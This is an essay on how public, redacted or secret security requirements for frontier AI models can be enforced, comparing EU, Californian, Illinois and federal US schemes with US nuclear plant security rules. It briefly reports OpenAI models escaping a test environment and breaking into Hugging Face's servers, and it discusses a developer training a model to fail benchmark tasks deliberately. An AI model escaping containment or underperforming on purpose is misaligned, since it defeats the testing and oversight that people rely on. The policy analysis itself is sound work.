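In the EU, the regulator gets information that the public may never see. The AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers may meet these obligations by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to adopt a framework, notify the Commission's AI Office of it, and report the measures they have implemented. The drafting chairs wrote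 the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies.

The public may see much less of a developer's framework under the EU's Code of Practice than under California's SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, though they keep the unredacted text. Under the Code, signatories send material to the regulator, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they publish summaries of their frameworks only when needed, with an exemption for some models. A company that operates in both places still has to publish a framework because of SB 53, so Europeans can read the Californian version.

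Article 78 of the AI Act requires regulators to keep information confidential, and the chapter applies this duty to what signatories send to the AI Office. Developers can therefore be more candid with the Office than on their websites, but the Office also becomes a target. Anyone who broke into its files could find descriptions of the defences of most of the world's leading developers in one place.

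The Code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The opening of this subject warned against the word "adequate", but the Code makes it more definite. Signatories must state which attackers their measures should stop, and the listed measures include background checks, isolated computing environments and independent external security reviews.

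METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has drafted a sample framework that shows how a company might write these commitments into its own. It covers encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored internal access and measures against disloyal staff. The duty does not apply to models weaker than an existing open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

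Notifying the regulator does not guarantee that it receives specifics. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of the measures in the framework and of the security a company would add as its models became more dangerous. In the November version of its sample, METR interprets this as covering how the signatory will meet its security commitments, which is more than the wording strictly requires. The reports on implemented measures may give the AI Office more detail. The Code also requires a changelog with every update, so a regulator can see when a company has weakened a commitment.

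The Commission can ask developers for missing information. According to the Future of Life Institute, it can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 through requests for information, access to models and even recalls. It could ask how many people can copy a model's weights, or request the last outside tester's report. The AI Office would need staff who know what to ask for and can judge the answers. When the Code was published, its drafting chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and recruit technical experts much faster, as the UK's AI Security Institute had.

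### Why a vague promise is hard to break

All of these laws penalise or correct a developer that departs from its framework, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove any commitment it could break. A company that makes specific commitments takes on more legal risk than one that does the same security work but makes vague ones. For example, a developer that promises outside testing every three months is in breach if it skips a quarter. If it had promised "regular" testing, it would probably not be in breach, and if it had promised testing "as appropriate", it could hardly be in breach at all.

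The published frameworks had this weakness before the state laws took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the documents of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, a supporting quotation, their reasons and a suggested improvement, so that others could check their judgments.

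Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent. In risk treatment, which includes information security against model theft, the median was 21 percent and the best-practice score was also 54 percent. A regulator can use this gap as evidence against the claim that more specific commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor had already made each of them.

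Most companies in the study used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some promised to develop protective measures later instead of naming them. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better for internal planning than for holding companies to account, and they considered it legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

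The study's scores measure whether companies made written commitments, not how secure they are, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their methods involve subjective judgment. A company with excellent security and a short document would score badly. People who grade published text also cannot easily tell a threshold that a developer has withheld from one that it never set. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to mark and explain redactions, so readers can conclude that a framework with no numbers and no marked redactions is vague rather than redacted.

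xAI's framework shows how this works in a security passage. It describes the thief that the company's security should stop as a "motivated non-state actor". This does say something, since it excludes foreign intelligence services and would presumably include a disgruntled employee. But a bored student and a ransomware gang with $50 million are both motivated non-state actors, and an inspector could justify passing or failing the same building depending on which one he had in mind. If the gang did steal the weights, the company could still argue that a state had helped it. RAND's SL3 would at least supply a description of the attacker and a list of measures.

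METR's sample takes the opposite approach and names measures, so the two texts fail in different places:

| Wording | What an inspector could check | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Motivated non-state actor" (xAI) | Whether a hired team can reach the weights | The team's skills, budget, time and starting access |
| Encryption of model weights (METR) | Whether stored weights are encrypted | Whether this covers weights in use, and who holds the keys |
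| Limits on unmonitored internal access (METR) | Which accounts can reach weights unobserved | How many such accounts are too many |
| Measures against insider threats (METR) | Whether the company has any | Which measures, for which staff |

An inspector could use the encryption line today to fail a developer that kept its weights unencrypted on a disk. The other two lines from the sample would catch only a company that had done nothing. Combining a named attacker with a list of measures would help more than lengthening either, because naming the attacker makes clear what the measures are for, and the measures give the inspector something to examine before a theft.

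Developers could include most of the missing items in a framework and redact them from the public version. For example, anyone with the full text could tell whether a developer had broken the commitment "No more than [redacted] accounts may have unmonitored access." Seeing the full text would not make a vague commitment such as "We limit unmonitored access as appropriate" any more enforceable. Redaction is therefore much less of a threat to enforcement than vagueness, and a legislature could allow generous redactions if it required the underlying text to be specific.

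### Can auditors and regulators supply the specifics?

Defenders of these laws can answer that the public wording matters less than it seems, because someone with access to the full text can fill in what the public version omits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

That answer is convincing for details a developer has redacted, but less so for details it never wrote down. An auditor who can read the limit of 12 accounts can check it by counting them. But the Illinois auditor reports on compliance with the Act and with the developer's framework, and the Act doesn't direct the auditor to decide how secure the weights ought to be. If the unredacted framework promises "appropriate" limits, an auditor who finds 40 unmonitored accounts can recommend fewer but will struggle to call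 the number a deviation from the framework.

An auditor can still narrow a vague promise by asking for the developer's internal procedures, which are usually more exact than its public documents. If the procedures allow 12 accounts and the auditor finds 40, the developer will struggle to argue that "appropriate" meant 40. The Act also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which gives the auditor a reason to ask who set the limit and who checks it. An auditor who visited several developers would learn what is normal in the industry, although confidentiality terms might prevent the auditor from reporting it.

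Illinois offers no direct evidence for any of this yet, because its audit duty does not begin until 2028. The press reports that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 offer indirect support. If the anonymous accounts of those reviews are correct, they suggest that reviewers with inside access can reach a fairly definite judgment even without an official marking scheme. Experience in the payment card industry is less encouraging, since outside assessors sometimes certified firms with serious unresolved weaknesses.

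Auditors may also lack the right skills. Illinois requires them to have, or hire, people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models", but someone who is expert at testing whether a model will help make a weapon may not know how to check a hardware limit on outgoing data. A sensible auditor would bring in security specialists, but the Act does not require it. California's AB 1405, a bill on a state register of AI auditors, addresses who may call themselves an auditor. A register can help exclude impostors, but it does little to help a competent auditor who has no standard to apply.

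Two changes would make these laws considerably stronger without much weakening security. The Illinois Attorney General could receive the unredacted audit report under the existing records exemption, so that the developer no longer decides which parts the Attorney General reads. The auditor could also publish how many of the framework's security commitments were specific enough to test. If the auditor could test only nine of a developer's 30 commitments, legislators would learn that most of them were too vague to test, and publishing those numbers would give almost no help to a thief.

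## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier AI models

Under the state laws, developers write their own frameworks and publish them with redactions. In June 2026, President Trump published an order that set up a federal government review of the most capable models before their release. Federal officials, by contrast, then wrote the terms of that review themselves and kept them from the public.

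Executive Order 14409 covers how the government examines models for hacking ability, not how developers should protect model weights. It is still relevant to security requirements because officials have withheld both the threshold that brings a model under review and the terms that then apply. A lawsuit over those terms has also forced the government to state its reasons for secrecy.

### What the order provides

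Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce two things.

One was "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording doesn't specify whether this means setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. NIST, the civilian standards body, has only a consulting role.

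The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access so they can strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Release to the general public may come later.

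Nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue based on the order alone.

The framework covers the security of model weights only while a model is under review. The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, which it does not define. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the framework, summarises press reports of the resulting requirements in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). According to these reports, the model stays in a high-security environment for 30 days, access to it is logged, and the developer's own employees face restrictions on using it. The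 Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers. The EU's AI Office faces the same problem with the reports it receives.

### A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework

The order describes the benchmarking process, not the framework, as "classified". The Next Web reported that the threshold is also classified and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". In the order, that phrase applies to the assessments of models, so the text may allow officials to treat the threshold differently.

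On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official told reporters that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This remark strongly suggests that in August officials regarded the framework as unclassified and chose to withhold it.

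Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* relays a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments. They asked that the government not interfere with developers' A/B tests, which compare versions of a model. The White House agreed, so three of the largest developers helped write terms that their smaller competitors could not read.

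Some of the framework's content has leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open-weight models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If that is right, publishing the framework would not be enough for developers to tell whether their models qualify. The term is also relative, so an unchanged model could meet the definition in July but no longer meet it by December.

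### The lawsuit and the two batches of records

Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to exemptions. The group sent its request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. None had produced any records by 1 September, when the group sued.

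In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, and the criteria for granting access to models. It expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds, which have the strongest claim to protection. This makes the case unusually useful for judging partial secrecy.

By mid-September the government had released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, posted extracts in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Redactions covered nearly everything, so he learned little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

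The parties then narrowed the request, and on 30 October the National Cyber Director's office answered for all four defendants. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog's account of the letter, describes a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. The government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total:

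| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The 132 pages and the 60 pages are probably separate batches. The September file is named as the science office's first production, while the October letter covers all four defendants and the narrower request. Some of the 60 pages date from as late as 17 September, two days after Marcus published his extracts, so those pages cannot have been in the earlier file. Press reports of a release and of a total refusal can therefore both be correct.

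Exemption 1 protects information classified for national security, and the letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August. He may have spoken imprecisely, the document may contain a few classified passages, or officials may have classified it after he spoke. The descriptions in the index do not show which explanation is correct.

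Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share cyber information with the government and with one another. The Act seems to fit lists that companies supplied better than terms that officials wrote. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and the government says it drew the trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists.

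Exemption 5 protects legal advice, presidential communications and the discussions that precede a decision. It applies more clearly to the May draft of the order than to a framework the White House has called complete. The draft is also the only record the government cites for the framework's legal authority, so the index does not point to a separate legal opinion on what officials may do under the framework.

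The letter's weakest claim is that the government cannot separate out and release any part of the records. The framework presumably repeats some of the published order, such as the 30-day limit, and releasing those lines could hardly harm anyone. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the rest deserves protection.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. Congress may review the document before the court does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised extensive oversight of AI companies. From January, a committee chair could subpoena the framework and, if necessary,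 read it in private.

### Reasons for keeping the test secret

The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong. Campus Technology warns that a detailed public benchmark could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Suppose the benchmark consists of 200 hacking tasks, and the framework covers any model that completes at least 120. If the tasks were public, a criminal group could run them on every model it can download, pick the best, and train it further on the tasks it failed.

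Publishing the test tasks could also make the results unreliable. A developer that wanted to avoid a 30-day delay could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying skill. An honest developer might include published tasks in its training data by accident, and a high score would then partly reflect memorization. These risks justify keeping tasks secret even when they would be of no use to criminals.

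It is harder to decide whether the threshold should be secret. A developer that knows the figure is 120 can stop at 119. But California publishes its computing threshold and accepts that some developers may stay just under it, because companies need to know whether the law applies to them. A developer can also gradually find the federal threshold by submitting successive versions of a model until the NSA designates one. The government could keep the score secret but describe the level in words, for example "able to break into a well-defended company network without human help". Developers would then have better notice, and criminals would learn almost nothing from the description.

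The trusted partners' names could reasonably be withheld for security as well. Thieves could use a public list to identify which organisations have access to an unreleased model, and a regional water company is probably easier to break into than the developer. In its index, the government instead gives a mainly commercial reason, the confidentiality of customer lists. Neither reason obviously justifies withholding the criteria for choosing the partners.

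The White House has offered little defence of withholding the procedure. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* summarises the White House's position as saying that some aspects of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, which is an argument for withholding tests rather than the procedure. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not respond when asked why the framework was private.

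### Who objects, and to what

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework. According to Campus Technology, they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The answer was to explain how the government would judge a model to be a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem. The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers toward Chinese ones.

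People who otherwise disagree about regulation have objected too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours enforceable federal rules, argued that the rulebook cannot work if only technology companies know its contents (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears excessive regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose words gave Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) its title, objected to rules that are both secret and voluntary.

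Thierer worries that officials can apply unpublished terms arbitrarily, while the non-profit worries that they can apply them too weakly. Neither can test these concerns without the text. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

Protect Democracy also argues that the secrecy could hinder safety research. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report and two outside evaluators had published their own analysis. Researchers working on the problem cannot tell whether the government's review covers this kind of escape, so they may duplicate its work or miss a gap. The government could tell them by listing the broad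 types of behaviour it tests for, without publishing any test tasks.

### Does federal purchasing make the review compulsory?

The order calls the framework voluntary, but the government is a large customer. Campus Technology argues that if agencies expect participation from firms seeking contracts or funding, leading developers may have little commercial choice but to take part. The review would then become an industry standard without the procedural protections of regulation.

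There is little evidence so far that the framework is linked to government purchasing, and the administration has not publicly confirmed any link. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House's cyber office was developing a plan under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. The order came a month later, and its section on model review does not make testing a condition of government deployment.

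The strength of any such pressure would depend on the developer. A company that earned 2 percent of its revenue from government could give up the contracts, while one that earned 30 percent probably could not. Purchasing would also work differently if agencies put the condition in writing. The Pentagon's cybersecurity clause for contractors, for example, points to a public list, so every bidder can read what it is agreeing to. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework instead relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Companies cannot check whether they have met that condition.

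Export controls are better evidence of compulsion. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In late June, OpenAI limited the distribution of new models to government-vetted partners at the government's request. Section 3 only rules out reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing, so it does not stop officials from using export law.

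Both episodes came before the framework existed, so they do not show how it works. But a developer that had watched them would hesitate to refuse a review. The scheme is therefore probably less voluntary for the few largest companies than the order implies, and purchasing is only part of the reason. Smaller companies, by contrast, may stay out. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms outside the briefings may not join because they know too little about the terms. Secrecy could therefore reduce participation in a scheme that depends on volunteers.

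In September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Head Topics' *CAISSI Stops Publishing Research Amid Leadership Vacuum and White House Oversight Shift* notes that the administration has not specified how it will monitor the companies' promises. Outside auditors could eventually provide some of the review the framework lacks, but only if someone tells them what to check.

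### How each withheld part fares on the four tests

The government makes decisions even under a voluntary scheme, chiefly whether a model is covered and which organisations get early access. Although such a scheme has no breaches for an inspector to find, the tests of notice, decision, contest and outside review apply to these decisions much as they would to a failed inspection.

| Withheld part | Notice | Decision | Contest | Outside review |
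|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Developers don't need them in advance | The NSA can score a model | Possible if the developer gets the results | Cleared reviewers |
| Threshold | A developer has to ask | The NSA can apply it | No published appeal | Cleared reviewers |
| Framework terms | Briefed companies only | Doubtful where terms lack definitions | No published appeal | A court or Congress, if either obtains the text |
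| Partner names and criteria | Chosen partners learn the result | Nobody outside can tell | Rejected firms have no published criteria to cite | A court or Congress, if either obtains the records |

The benchmark can be fair even though it is secret, provided that developers receive an explanation of their results, just as an exam can be fair when students have not seen the questions beforehand. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could be enough for a developer to show that the NSA had tested an outdated version. It would help to require the government to share them.

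The framework's terms are the least well disclosed, although they need secrecy least. Even the companies in the process may lack proper notice of them. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that those companies were "essentially relying on memory" of the framework. An engineer who has to set up a secure environment for the review cannot work reliably from a colleague's recollection of a meeting. If a company and the government later disagree about the terms, only the government has the document.

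Outside review of the testing itself has also become harder. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people hope that closer ties to the White House will bring it more money and prominence.

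Outsiders could have used the centre's earlier reports as a rough check on the classified results. If the NSA had cleared a model that the centre had publicly found to be good at hacking, Congress would have had reason to ask why. But the government's testing was never fully open. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements giving NIST access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency either.

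### What the government could publish

Officials could publish the review procedure now, with little risk to the benchmark. The public version could name the office that receives a model, the information a developer must supply, the people who may handle the weights, and the deadline for an answer. It could also state the criteria for trusted partners, such as a minimum security standard and a role in running critical infrastructure. If the framework's seven pages contain any test details, officials could move them to an unpublished annex. Publication would help smaller developers most, since the largest already roughly know the terms.

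Publishing an appeals process would be just as safe. The government could let a developer ask for a second test by a different team, see the log of the disputed run, and put its case to a cleared official outside the NSA. The public needs to know that these steps exist and how long they take, but only the participants need to see the log. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, a developer could not force the government to follow the process, but if the government had publicly promised to follow it, a refusal would be visible.

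Yearly totals need more care, because there are few frontier developers. Suppose three models have public scores of 70, 62 and 55 on an independent hacking test, and the government reveals that it designated the first two but not the third. Anyone could then infer that the threshold corresponds to a public score between 55 and 62. A few more named results would narrow the range.

Publishing totals without names would avoid most of this. An annual report could give the number of models submitted, the number designated, the typical length of a review and the number of appeals, all after a delay of several months. In a year with only two or three submissions, the government could give a range or combine two years. The October index already gives one such total, showing that officials sent 28 messages identifying trusted partners over 12 weeks, starting more than a month before the date on the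 framework. The index does not name any partner or reveal anything about the benchmark.

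## Nuclear power plants: a published threat with restricted details

In the United States, anyone can read what kind of attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, but only certain people may read how many attackers there are or how large a bomb they bring. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian plants, enforces the restricted version by approving each plant's security plan and then staging mock attacks. Some of the thresholds are secret, as they are under the White House's framework for AI models, but here the procedure is public.

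### What the public regulation reveals

The description of the attackers is called the plant's design basis threat. The NRC wrote the first one in 1977. It covered intruders with hand-held weapons and possibly some inside information, according to the history in the federal appeals court ruling *Public Citizen v. NRC* (9th Cir. 2009). The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center. It issued the current version in *Design Basis Threat* (2007).

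The NRC calls the public text a "general description" of the attackers, but it is fairly vivid. *Purpose and scope*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), describes attackers who have military training, are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They may arrive by land or water, in one group or several, and an employee may open a door for them, disable the alarms or join the fighting.

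| Part of the threat | What the public regulation says | What a plant still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Trained, suicidal, in one or more groups | How many |
| Weapons | "hand-held automatic weapons", silencers, explosives | The exact list |
| Vehicle bomb | By land or water, perhaps timed with an assault | The largest size |
| Inside help | Active, passive or both | How many insiders, with what access |
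| Hacking | "A cyber attack" | The hackers' skills and starting access |

The public description of hackers is only the three words in the last row. An inspector could not fail a plant on those words alone, though a separate regulation covers the protection of a plant's digital systems.

The public text describes what the attackers can do but not who sends them. In 2007 the NRC explained that the rule does not focus on the attackers' "identity, sponsorship, or nationality". This avoids the difficulty with xAI's "motivated non-state actor", because a plant that fails to stop an attack cannot excuse itself by arguing that a foreign government paid the attackers. However, an older rule exempts plants from defending against the full range of modern weapons, which the NRC regards as the armed forces' job.

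An attacker learns little from reading that plants prepare for guns, bombs and disloyal staff. He would learn more from the number of attackers they prepare for. That number is a strength threshold, which is usually safe to publish, but attackers can exceed this one by recruiting. A gang that knew a plant had prepared for six attackers could bring nine. So a strength threshold is safe to publish only if attackers cannot easily exceed it.

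Even the number of attackers has leaked before. Nuclear Engineering International calls it "well-known" that in the 1990s the NRC assumed a single team of three, helped by one insider who supplied information but did not fight. The NRC has since raised the number, so the old figure would mislead anyone who relied on it. The change was probably expensive, though, because a plant that must defeat more attackers may need more guards and stronger barriers.

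### From the threat to a mock attack

According to *Nuclear Power*, testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides what threat plants must be able to defend against. Plants then submit new security plans to meet that threat, and the NRC tests whether they can. When the NRC enlarged the threat in April 2003, every plant had to submit a new plan and be tested again.

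A plant first identifies its "target sets", the groups of equipment that attackers would have to disable together to cause a dangerous release of radiation. For example, if a reactor has two cooling pumps and needs only one, attackers have to disable both. The plant then designs its defences so that guards can detect intruders, assess what they are doing, intercept them and stop them before they disable a complete set. It describes these defences in a physical security plan, a training plan, a contingency plan and a cybersecurity plan. A list of target sets would be close to instructions for sabotage, so it has to stay secret whatever else the NRC publishes.

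NRC staff review the plans before a new plant operates, and inspectors later check whether the plant follows them. Reviewers can still misjudge a plan that looks sound on paper, which is the usual weakness of an outcome-based standard. The mock attack reduces this problem. A 2005 law codified the NRC's existing requirement for such an exercise at each plant every three years (Congressional Research Service, 2006). A force from outside the plant tries to enter its vital area and damage or destroy key equipment while the NRC monitors.

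Everyone running the exercise works from the same restricted description of the threat, so the result is fairly definite. Suppose the document specifies six attackers and one insider (these figures are invented). If six mock attackers reach both cooling pumps, the plant has a problem that its managers cannot dismiss as an inspector's opinion. The managers also hold the document, so they could object if the organisers sent eight.

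A plant can do well in an exercise because its guards learned the scenario in advance. GAO observed one mock attack in which somebody had failed to protect information about the planned scenario, which may have helped the guards perform better. The scenario therefore has to be kept from the regulated firm until the exercise begins, as well as from terrorists. The description of the assumed attackers needs a different list of readers, because the guards have to know what sort of force to prepare for but must not know where it will attack in the exercise.

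### Safeguards Information

Most of these details belong to a legal category called Safeguards Information. It is controlled rather than classified, so a plant's engineers and guards can read it without a government security clearance. Information on how to design nuclear weapons belongs to a separate, stricter category called Restricted Data.

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act creates the category of Safeguards Information. It covers details that identify a particular plant's security measures, including its plans, procedures and equipment, and the location of certain equipment vital to safety. The NRC may restrict these details only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. The Act also requires the NRC to apply the minimum restrictions needed and allows a court to review whether the category applies.

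The handling rules are in sections 73.21 to 73.23 of the NRC's regulations. A reader must have a need to know the information and pass a background check, which includes fingerprints, an FBI criminal record search, employment history, education and references. The holder must keep documents under control while using them and lock them in a secure container afterwards. Lighter rules, called "modified handling", apply to less dangerous materials.

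The regulations require "any person, whether or not a licensee" who produces, receives or acquires the information to protect it, so they cover a consultant or a journalist who obtains a guard schedule as well as the plant. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would bind only the people who signed it. Violators face civil fines, and wilful violations can lead to criminal prosecution.

These rules give a plant notice of what it must do, but they are inconvenient. Under the existing rules, Safeguards Information has to stay on standalone computers, and people may discuss it by telephone only over NRC-approved technology. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change much of the nuclear security regime, acknowledges that the agency has historically expected people to treat this information more like classified material. That is a heavy burden for a company designing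 a new reactor, because its engineers want to work on the building and its defences together.

The proposal would let engineers view the information through a remote desktop on networked computers, leaving no copy on their own machines. The system holding the information would have to follow NIST SP 800-171, the public list of security requirements that also binds defence contractors. Calls could use commercial encryption that meets the federal FIPS 140 standard, without separate NRC approval. The NRC argues that the present rules do not fit the threat, because the design basis threat concentrates on non-state attackers. That may be right, but defence contractors' poor record with the same list suggests that somebody should inspect the new systems.

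### Secret orders and the return to public rulemaking

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued orders to plants in February 2002, January 2003 and April 2003, and withheld them from the public as Safeguards Information. The April order changed the design basis threat itself, so for a time the published regulation described a weaker enemy than the one plants had to defeat. GAO describes the changes in general terms: more attackers, a refined and longer list of weapons, and a larger maximum vehicle bomb.

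The NRC had good reason to use orders, because the plants needed to act at once and public rulemaking can take years, but this urgency was a less convincing reason to leave the regulation unchanged. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, sued the NRC, arguing that it had unlawfully revised the rule without the required procedure. The NRC agreed to hold a rulemaking, and the case ended without a judgment.

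The NRC (2005) then proposed to turn the April 2003 requirements into a general rule for plants. Congress had meanwhile told it to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, attacks by large teams, and threats from the air and water. People outside the industry could now respond. An advocacy group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned for shields of steel beams and cables around vital buildings to break up an approaching airliner. The attorneys general of seven states had written in support.

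The final rule added waterborne attacks, attacks by multiple groups and hacking, but left out aircraft attacks. The commissioners' disagreement is also public. The NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* shows that the chairman, Dale Klein, approved the package with edits, while Commissioner Jaczko disapproved part of it.

The published list of threats did not include aircraft, so people could argue that it should without knowing the number of gunmen. If the regulation had required only that plants defeat the threat in a restricted annex, it would have protected the same secrets but also hidden the decision to leave aircraft out.

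### Did the industry soften the threat?

Public comment helps much less with the restricted part of the threat, because outsiders cannot comment on numbers they have not seen. The nuclear companies see the numbers because they have to comply with them, so they can privately influence how the NRC defines the threat. In 2006 the government's auditors examined how the NRC had handled this influence.

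GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found the process generally logical and well defined. Trained NRC staff recommended changes based on their analysis of what terrorists had shown they could do. The final number of attackers generally matched the recommendation, but other important elements did not. The staff changed some of their recommendations after the industry objected to certain proposals, including some of the weapons.

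NRC officials told GAO that further analysis of intelligence explained the changes. GAO did not conclude that this was false, but it found that the process "created the appearance" that the NRC had based the changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, instead of what terrorists might bring. Companies can have both expertise about a weapon and a financial interest in leaving it off the list. If nobody records why a weapon was removed, a later reviewer cannot tell whether the companies' expertise or their financial interest led the staff to remove it.

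The audit is good evidence that outside review can work without publishing the restricted details. GAO's staff could examine those details, and they put further information in a classified version of the report. The public version informed Congress that the NRC had removed certain weapons from the threat after companies complained, without revealing to terrorists which ones.

It also changed the NRC's procedure. GAO records that the NRC's threat assessment staff now give senior management their own initial assessment before they collect the industry's views. Another office evaluates the feedback first. An auditor can therefore compare the initial assessment with the final threat and ask who made each change.

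GAO's other recommendation, that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for approving changes, fared less well, at least at first. In the 2007 rule, the NRC said that the threat should include what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. But as the Ninth Circuit noted, the NRC acknowledged that it had deliberately not spelled out a standard, to keep its flexibility. The test also makes the definition of the threat depend on what is feasible to defend against, which is the consideration that worried GAO. There is a sensible case for this, since a utility cannot maintain military defenses such as an air force. However, a plant can fully satisfy the rule and still be unable to stop an attack that the NRC considers credible.

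### What outsiders can challenge in court

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace, joined by New York State, asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the 2007 rule. They objected mainly that the rule omitted aircraft. They also argued that the NRC had improperly relied on information the public could not see.

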